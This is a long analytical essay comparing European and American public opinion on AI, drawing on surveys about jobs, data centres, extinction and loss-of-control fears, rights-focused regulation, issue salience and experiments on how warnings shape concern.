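Data centres are a plausible source of Americans' dislike of AI. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news. The European figures were between a third and a half of that, or roughly 21% to 32%. Fortune reports that data centres also became a prominent issue in major American political races in 2026. But the dislike could come first, since people who already dislike AI have a reason to oppose data centres. Comparing attitudes to AI among Americans who live near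 data centres and those who don't would help, but Dessewffy's article doesn't include that comparison.

YouGov found that 33% to 36% of people in the English-speaking countries were worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 21% to 28% in the continental European ones. Among people under 30, the ranges were 40% to 49% in the English-speaking countries and 23% to 38% in the continental ones.

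These are expectations, but Dessewffy's explanation is about losses people have already felt. YouGov found no such divide when it asked workers about their current jobs, with between 67% and 80% in every country not worried. Britons and Australians were the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (66% in both countries), so layoffs in the United States can't fully explain the divide in expectations.

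Many Europeans also worry about AI's effect on jobs. Even in the least pessimistic of YouGov's nine countries, 45% expected a net loss of jobs. In 2026, Pew found that across 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) compares young Americans, 55% of whom are mainly concerned about AI, with younger European workers, among whom the European Commission has found similar fears about jobs. If these fears are growing in Europe too, the gap in mood between Europeans and Americans may narrow.

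Greater use of AI is a weaker explanation. Mandate found that 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons. Spaniards are also more positive about AI, and Gallup found that people who use AI more generally feel better about it and trust it more. But Britons use chatbots less than Americans and are, if anything, slightly less negative about AI.

Americans are using AI more, but their opinion of it hasn't improved. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that far more adults used chatbots than in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them daily, but more adults still expected AI to harm society than to help it. Roser reports that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. Even among daily users, 68% told Gallup they were worried. Diego-Rosell cautions that Gallup can't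 tell whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether comfortable people choose to use it.

Living in the country that builds the most advanced AI doesn't seem to affect opinion much in itself. Canadians and Australians are about as negative as Americans, though their countries have no AI companies on the scale of OpenAI or Google. China has leading AI companies, and Begeek reports that people there are much more optimistic than Americans. The companies could still affect opinion indirectly, by building data centres or getting heavy news coverage.

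In Pew's survey, people in France and Germany were slightly more likely than Americans to have heard a lot about AI but much less likely to be mainly concerned about it, so how much people have heard doesn't explain the gap in concern. Spaniards had heard the least.

The content of the news is a better candidate explanation. Gault notes that AI insiders have repeatedly told Americans in recent months that the technology could end all life on Earth, and Chalfant contrasts Washington's talk of doom with the milder mood elsewhere. English-language media could spread that talk of doom to other countries. Diego-Rosell named six countries alongside the United States as the most worried. English is a main or official language in all of them except the Netherlands, where most people speak it well.

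But most Swedes and Danes speak English well too. Only 31% of Swedes were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, and 42% of Danes told YouGov that AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Singapore, where English is an official language, is among the optimistic countries in Gallup's survey. The timing also counts against media coverage as an explanation, because Pew and YouGov had found Americans unusually negative by August 2025, a year before the warnings of 2026. None of these surveys measured what people had read or watched, so the effect of media coverage remains a guess.

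### Why the French match Americans on extinction

Public First found that 62.3% of the French and 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In Pew's survey a year earlier, the French were 15 percentage points less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned about AI.

These results are compatible because people answer a general question about AI by combining everything they associate with it. A nurse in Lille might like the software that writes up her notes, worry about her daughter's career and tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited. She could still think there is a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, since the software's usefulness to her doesn't reduce that risk.

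A group can feel more positive about AI than other people do and also be more afraid that it will cause human extinction. Gallup found that frequent users of AI generally feel more positive about it, but in YouGov's 2023 poll of Americans, frequent users were more worried that it would end the human race.

Opinions about everyday AI and about extinction may also have different origins. People judge everyday AI by what it does at work, in their children's schools or to their electricity bills, which varies between countries. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so the French and Americans rely on much the same warnings from the same few companies. Public First also interviewed both groups just after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown had made the news. These shared influences would explain why their answers are so similar, but no one has tested this.

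The general mood about AI in France may not have been very far from that in the United States. English and colleagues found the French the most sceptical of seven EU publics in autumn 2025, and French opinion may have worsened further by September 2026.

Germans and Spaniards, who were clearly less worried about extinction than the French, were also less worried about it than Americans, though this gap is much smaller than the one in general concern about AI, at least for Germans. They were 21 points less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned about AI in Pew's survey, but at most about 8 points less likely to see a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity. The second gap may be smaller partly because "moderate" is an easy answer to choose.

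A different scale might show more or less disagreement. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total 10 points higher than the American figure in Public First's poll that month. No one has asked the French Quinnipiac's question.

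## Which AI harms do Europeans put ahead of catastrophe?

In surveys that cover several AI harms, Europeans worry a lot about faked content, fraud, misuse of personal data and job losses. Most of the published results include no figure for extinction or loss of control, so they can't show whether Europeans worry more about these harms than about catastrophe. Where the results do include loss of control, Europeans worry about it about as much as they do about job losses.

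### What a rights-focused framing is

Under a rights-focused framing, people judge AI by how particular uses affect rights such as privacy, equal treatment or a fair hearing. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example. Its stated aim is to encourage the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Many of its duties apply to specific uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Loss of control is harder to address this way, because a system that nobody can stop is dangerous whatever its intended use. The Act covers some risks on that scale through separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

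*Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (Euronews, 2026) reported a poll on data protection as the EU was considering whether to write into law an argument Meta already uses to justify training AI on Europeans' public posts. A 2025 Eurobarometer survey on AI at work found, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, that more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, but 84% wanted them managed carefully to protect privacy and keep workplace decisions transparent.

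The German questionnaire in YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) also has no question about extinction or loss of control. It covers AI's effect on society and economic growth, regulation, the EU's rules for social media companies (42% of Germans find them too relaxed and 7% too tight), political adverts and whether European technology firms can compete. Germans who feared extinction or loss of control could express this only through negative answers about AI in general.

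The scarcity of European figures on catastrophe is therefore no evidence that the public is calm.

### Safety, rights and ethics in one answer

In OpinionWay's French survey, 62% wanted AI directed primarily towards "safety, rights and ethics", while 21% chose "performance and innovation". CeSIA presents this as a three-to-one preference, though about 17% must have chosen neither.

The 62% doesn't measure how many French people put rights first, because the answer combines rights with safety. The French word *sécurité* also covers security against crime and hacking, which makes the answer even broader. People with very different worries could choose the same answer, as with the survey's question on international bans, and some of their demands could conflict. For instance, monitoring chatbot conversations for signs that a user is building a weapon may make people safer, but it intrudes on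 their privacy.

The survey also suggests that people often have both kinds of concern. Since 75% feared losing control of some AI systems, at least 37% of the sample must have had that fear and also chosen "safety, rights and ethics".

Researchers can separate bundled preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. If packages with a certain feature win more often, the feature itself must be attracting people. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in seven countries. They set out choices between innovation and safety, public oversight and self-regulation, and national and international rules. A version with rights and safety as separate features would show which accounts for more of the French 62%.

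### Jobs and the 11-country survey

Sacchi and Buzzelli argue that the public wants AI regulated for its effect on jobs as well as for safety. Their evidence is a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries: Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea.

The survey is old for this subject, since respondents answered well before the alarming news of 2026. The article's summary dates the interviews to spring 2024, while its main text says 2024 to 2025. Sacchi and Buzzelli call the results a baseline.

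The survey found majorities in all 11 countries for an independent authority over generative AI. That support doesn't show which harms people had in mind, because such an authority could deal with deepfakes, discrimination, layoffs or dangerous models.

The survey's experiment presented different employment outcomes when firms use AI, and measured how strictly people wanted workplace AI regulated in each case. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared without raising firms' profits, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

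Respondents seem to have treated profit as partly making up for the job losses. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people to be angriest when a company gets richer by dismissing its staff. They may have assumed that a profitable firm would hire again later, or that layoffs with no gain are pointless.

People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the employment outcome changed opinions across the political spectrum. Voters for radical-right parties responded to it as much as other voters. This suggests that many people have no fixed view on how strictly to regulate workplace AI, and will accept more AI at work if they expect it to lead to new jobs.

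These findings don't show that voters put jobs ahead of safety. As the article describes it, the experiment varied what happened to employment and profits, but not whether the AI could escape human control. To compare economic concerns with safety concerns, researchers would have to vary both in the same scenario. The article's title, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, is fair as long as readers don't take "not just" to mean "more than".

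Europeans are also sharply divided over what generative AI means for their job security, according to a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in seven EU countries and the United Kingdom, reported in the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*.

### Surveys that compare harms

Several surveys have measured worry about multiple AI harms in more than one European country. None is ideal, because each lists different harms and measures worry differently.

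The official EU figures come from the autumn 2025 Eurobarometer. According to Evangelical Focus' *7 in 10 Europeans ‘highly worried’ about disinformation and fake AI-created content*, AI-generated fakes were the top concern in Germany, Sweden, Belgium and Denmark, among other countries. They worried 73% of respondents in the Netherlands and Finland and 84% in Cyprus. In France, hate speech came first, with 72%. The survey also covered threats to public debate and personal data that don't involve AI, so AI-generated fakes rank high even when compared with other kinds of threats.

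Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) covers parents and teenagers. At least 84% of parents were concerned about each AI risk in the survey, including inaccurate information, impersonation and misuse of data. Among teenagers, the range was 56% to 72%. Because parents' concern was so high for every risk, differences of a few points give little indication of which risks they would tackle first.

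CARMA, a media analysis company, surveyed nearly 6,000 people in 19 countries. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that cybercrime, hacking and AI-enabled fraud worried them most, followed by misinformation and deepfakes. This ranking combines all 19 countries, so it may not hold in France or Germany. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI*, which may be a different edition of the study, lists 300 respondents in each of those two countries. Samples that small have a margin of error of nearly 6 points, too wide to rank harms with similar scores.

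Two other surveys have results on loss of control. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) lists job losses, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors among the most common concerns in Public First's 15-country poll of June 2026. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

The second is the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. They also report that concern about losing control of AI is around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's.

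| Survey | Where | Leading worries | Loss of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer, autumn 2025 | EU | AI-generated fakes, disinformation, hate speech | No figure published with these | Evangelical Focus |
| Families survey, 2026 | EU parents and teenagers | False information, impersonation, misuse of data | No figure published with these | Common Sense Media |
| CARMA | 19 countries | Cybercrime and fraud, then misinformation and deepfakes | No figure published with these | TechRound |
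| Public First, June 2026 | 15 countries, three of them in continental Europe | Jobs, loss of control, misuse | Among the most common worries | Zhang and Johnson |
| Seismic, June 2025 | Five countries, three of them in continental Europe | Relationships (60%), jobs (57%) | Around 60% | Trippenbach and colleagues |

Loss of control may be missing from the first three surveys' results because nobody asked about it, or because it scored too low to report. The last two surveys make it more plausible that nobody asked. But both combine continental Europeans with people elsewhere, and respondents in the United States could be raising the figures.

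People can worry about losing control of AI as much as they worry about jobs and still think human extinction is far-fetched. No multi-country survey seems to have asked continental Europeans to rate extinction alongside deepfakes, privacy and unemployment.

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports how people in nine countries view AI's effect on different areas of life. They were typically most negative about its effect on jobs, the news media and older people, and most positive about healthcare and everyday tasks. This helps to explain why Europeans can be positive about AI in general and still want strict rules for some uses.

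### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics think the focus on extinction is harmful. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essay in the magazine Noema argued that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It also said that work on present harms could reduce the long-term danger, so little would be lost by putting present harms first.

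*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third experiments included only Americans (3,000 and 4,800), while the second included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

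The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower ratings of its capacity to cause present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did.

The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, in which headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, about three or four tests would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

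The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points instead. Working back from its reported P value of 0.45, the 95% interval for that effect is

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.11}{0.755} \approx 0.11 \pm 0.29$$

or anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in the second experiment is therefore unlikely among the third experiment's participants. The two experiments did differ, however. Half the second sample was British, and each participant in it rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in the third rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't report the British answers separately, so it can't rule out that Britons reacted differently.

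In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That careful wording seems right, because the experiments measured ratings minutes after people had read a few headlines, and a rating scale lets people be worried about everything at once. Parliamentary time, research money and front-page space are limited, so the complaint about regulators and researchers could still be true even if the public can keep both dangers in mind.

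Participants in the third experiment also rated AI as less capable of causing existential outcomes than present harms, and existential outcomes as clearly less likely. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which probably explains part of the difference in likelihood, since far more Americans expect extinction from AI within 50 years than within 10. The time limit can't explain the difference in capability ratings, because the capability question had no deadline.

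Participants rated the impact of the two types of harm about equally, even though one of them could end humanity. They may have given high ratings to anything that sounded bad, as Americans seem to have done when rating the risks of superintelligence.

### Which warnings make people act?

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which warnings about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages on six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

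The weapons result complicates the researchers' conclusion that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. A mass-casualty weapon is also a catastrophic risk, and messages about it did better with Americans than those on inequality and mental health, though the researchers suspect that the tense international situation raised the weapons scores.

Each theme's result also depended on only three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did badly enough to lower the result for the whole mental health theme. Without it, participants would have picked mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Better-written messages might have helped existential risk too, though it ranked last or second to last in most groups of respondents and fourth among those aged 18 to 24.

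These results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's because the two studies measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, while Trippenbach and colleagues tested which subject people find most compelling when they have to choose. Someone can read about extinction, remain just as worried about deepfakes, and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs. In both studies, present harms made a stronger impression on most people than extinction did.

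A forced choice also can't show that a message has no effect. Every set produces one "least compelling" message, even if the participant would have acted on all four. A message about existential risk could come last and still persuade some people whom a message about jobs would not. Testing this would have required showing each message to a separate group and counting how many people signed something.

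Neither study included anyone in continental Europe. Hoes and Gilardi's British participants come closest, but British views of AI are closer to American views than to continental ones. The finding on distraction may well hold on the continent too, since it concerns how people handle two worries at once. The ranking of messages is less likely to hold. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Europeans are more optimistic than Americans about AI at work and generally have stronger labour protections, so a warning about jobs that persuades Americans could fail to persuade Europeans.

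## Is European concern growing, and how much does it matter to people?

Repeated surveys show no general rise in concern about AI in continental Europe up to April 2026. In Britain, official statistics show a clear rise by June 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown made the news in September 2026. No pollster appears to have published a continental series that runs past that month, so the effect of these events on continental opinion is unmeasured.

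Measuring a trend requires asking similar people the same question at least twice. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that such data on AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots. Almost every European poll on extinction or a pause in AI development is also a snapshot.

### Nine continental countries since 2022

The longest European series is about AI in general. Ipsos has asked people every year since 2022 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI reports that the share agreeing rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025.

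Ipsos (2026) next interviewed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Agreement in Germany fell to 37%, from 49% a year earlier, returning to its 2022 level. In France it fell by 3 points, but most of the earlier rise remained.

| Country | More benefits: 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Nervous: 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 42% | 49% | 37% | 46% | 46% | 41% |
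| France | 37% | 41% | 38% | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| Italy | 55% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 44% | 45% |
| Spain | 50% | 53% | 54% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 43% | 38% | 50% | 52% | 47% |
| Poland | 47% | 50% | 47% | 38% | 40% | 37% |
| Sweden | 39% | 43% | 47% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Belgium | 39% | 41% | 41% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Hungary | 48% | 48% | 50% | 46% | 55% | 50% |

Even if Ipsos interviewed only 500 Germans each time, the margin of error on the German change would be

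$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{500} + \frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{500}} \approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points, half the size of the fall. The other eight countries moved by 5 points or less between 2025 and 2026, some up and some down, and their average barely changed.

The share of Germans who said AI made them nervous also fell that year, by 5 points, while the share who said it excited them fell by 8. The share who said AI had profoundly changed their daily lives fell from 40% to 33%, even though the technology had spread further. This looks more like disappointment than fear, and Ipsos asks whether AI is failing to live up to expectations. Germans' trust in AI companies to protect personal data hardly changed, so they weren't simply agreeing with fewer statements of every kind.

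Nervousness was lower in 2026 than in 2023 in six of the nine countries and higher in the other three. Ipsos finds that almost all of the increase since 2022 came in the first year, when ChatGPT appeared.

### Can fear of extinction grow while nervousness stays flat?

US polling suggests that fear of human extinction from AI can grow even when general nervousness about AI does not. The share of Americans who say AI products make them nervous has been 63% or 64% in every Ipsos survey since 2023. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while barely changing among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

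Part of the liberal increase may have come after April 2026, when the latest Ipsos survey ended. A question about products and services probably makes people think of chatbots and online shops, so the answers could easily fail to reflect a growing fear of much larger dangers. If nervousness is flat in France or Italy, that is weak evidence that fear of extinction is flat there too.

The nearest thing to a continental trend on extinction comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, where the Dutch figure rose from about 11% to 19%. The samples are so small that this rise is plausible but far from certain.

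### Britain

The best British figures come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The share of adults in Great Britain who thought AI had more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026 (ONS, 2026). ONS drew its sample at random from people who had answered its earlier surveys, and 3,510 responded, so it is less likely than a volunteer panel to over-represent heavy internet users.

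Over the same period, fewer people answered "don't know", which can raise the shares for all other answers. Among those who gave another answer, the share seeing more risks still rose from 28% in August 2024 to 40%. ONS also changed the definition of AI it showed respondents and added self-driving vehicles to the examples. That may have made some people think of accidents, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

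ONS also asked whether AI would benefit respondents personally. The share who disagreed rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The share who agreed was nearly the same at the start and end (38% and 36%), while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. ONS didn't follow the same individuals, but the simplest explanation is that many neutral people became negative and few supporters changed their minds.

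This rise came before September, so that month's warnings can at most have sped up a change already under way. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found worry growing after the warnings, and Ipsos (2026) reported record British anxiety about technology in a preview of its Global Trends survey.

The British figures also make the German ones harder to interpret. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The share who were nervous also fell slightly, from 65% to 62%, even though ONS found many more people seeing mainly risks. Opinion thus soured in a way that was visible in the answers to Ipsos' question on benefits but not in those on nervousness. The same could have happened in Germany, where disappointment and a growing sense of risk would both lower the share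 who see more benefits. A German series like that of ONS would help to distinguish between these two explanations, but none seems to exist.

### How much AI matters compared with other issues

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A person can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity but rarely think about it.

When Public First asked people in 15 countries in June 2026 what worried them most about the next five years, slightly more than one in three included the development of AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports that this put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. GZERO Media gives no separate figures for France, Germany or Poland, and the average could hide large differences between countries, because the other 12 range from the United States to Nigeria and Vietnam.

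France and Germany were among the five countries where people were most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. But someone who expects AI to do harm may still care much more about their heating bill.

Asking about the next five years probably made AI a more likely answer, because it leads people to think of things that are still coming, such as AI. Public First also asked many other questions about AI, and if some of them came first, respondents already had it in mind.

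ONS asks instead about important issues facing the UK today. In June 2026, 88% chose the cost of living, 78% the health service and 59% immigration. AI isn't among the eight issues that ONS names as commonly reported, though respondents may not have had it as an option. The share choosing employment, which is among the eight, rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, so some of the concern about employment may be concern about AI.

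In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, half of Britons said that when AI came up they thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society, while 18% said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival. The figures were essentially the same as when YouGov had last asked, even though the summit had filled the news with warnings about human extinction.

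### Why parties say so little

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that neither AI nor automation featured prominently in party programmes or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. To find out whether voters wanted parties to say more about either, they surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in late 2024.

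Among those who saw no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Many had a limited understanding of the subject. Only 24% knew that chatbots like ChatGPT work by prediction, and when people described AI's likely effect on jobs in their own words, 30% of answers were "don't know" or too unclear to classify.

The researchers then measured whether people would act on their concern. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition on Change.org, and about 3% signed a real one that they could click through to at the end of the survey. The researchers point out that the same 3% rate across the whole population would mean 3.3 million signatures in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy, but no campaign can put its petition in front of everyone, as the survey did with its respondents. The 43% almost certainly overstates willingness to act. The 3% probably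 understates concern, because some people who said they would sign but didn't may have cared and disliked the extra steps.

The other participants read a short optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech about AI by a fictional politician. The pessimistic speech raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the speeches didn't make people more willing to act. Those who read an optimistic or balanced one were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition than those who read nothing.

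The speeches also brought people's views of AI closer together, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who already liked AI and the optimistic one had more effect on people who didn't. Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain the parties' silence, since a party gains little from an issue that doesn't motivate its supporters or set them against its opponents.

The explanation is plausible for 2024, but the experiment's speeches had no party labels, which usually divide voters, so nobody could reject a speech because a disliked leader had made it. American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023 but were 17 points apart by September 2026, shortly after Donald Trump had rejected new guardrails. Whatever caused that split, it shows that left-right agreement on AI can disappear within three years. The research is also limited to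 jobs and automation, not extinction, and parties may have begun to say more about AI since the events of 2026.

### How wording and news move the answers

People who have never considered a pause in AI development have to form an opinion when the pollster asks, using whatever comes to mind, whereas someone who has argued about immigration for years already has one. Their answers therefore depend partly on whether the question mentions safety or falling behind, and an alarming headline they saw that morning counts for more than it would a month later. Party positions would normally give them something steadier to go on.

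The fictitious speeches give an idea of the size of the effect. The pessimistic and optimistic versions produced answers about 9 points apart on whether politicians should intervene, nearly as large as the 10-point range across Public First's six countries in September. The speeches were only three paragraphs long, much less than people would see in a week of front-page news.

Many people have no settled view. Dessewffy reports that in five continental countries, more than four in ten people were neutral or undecided about AI's merits. In Britain, 2,000 people responded to seven statements about AI for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), and between 25% and 34% neither agreed nor disagreed, depending on the statement.

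Undecided people alone are unlikely to overturn the clearest results, however. To erase the lead in France for suspending the most advanced models, more than nine in ten of those who chose neither answer would have to favour continuing. The greater uncertainty is how many people picked a side but don't hold the view strongly, which a single percentage can't show.

Poll totals can stay steady even when people hold their views loosely, because one person's change of mind often cancels out another's. Most of Ipsos' continental figures moved by only a few points in a year. News shifts the totals when it pushes many people the same way at once. The share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of extinction was still only 7% in February 2022, so most of the rise to 17% came within about 15 months. YouGov found no increase for any other cause on the list. Yet Britons were no more likely than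 before to expect human extinction within their lifetime, and only about one in ten did.
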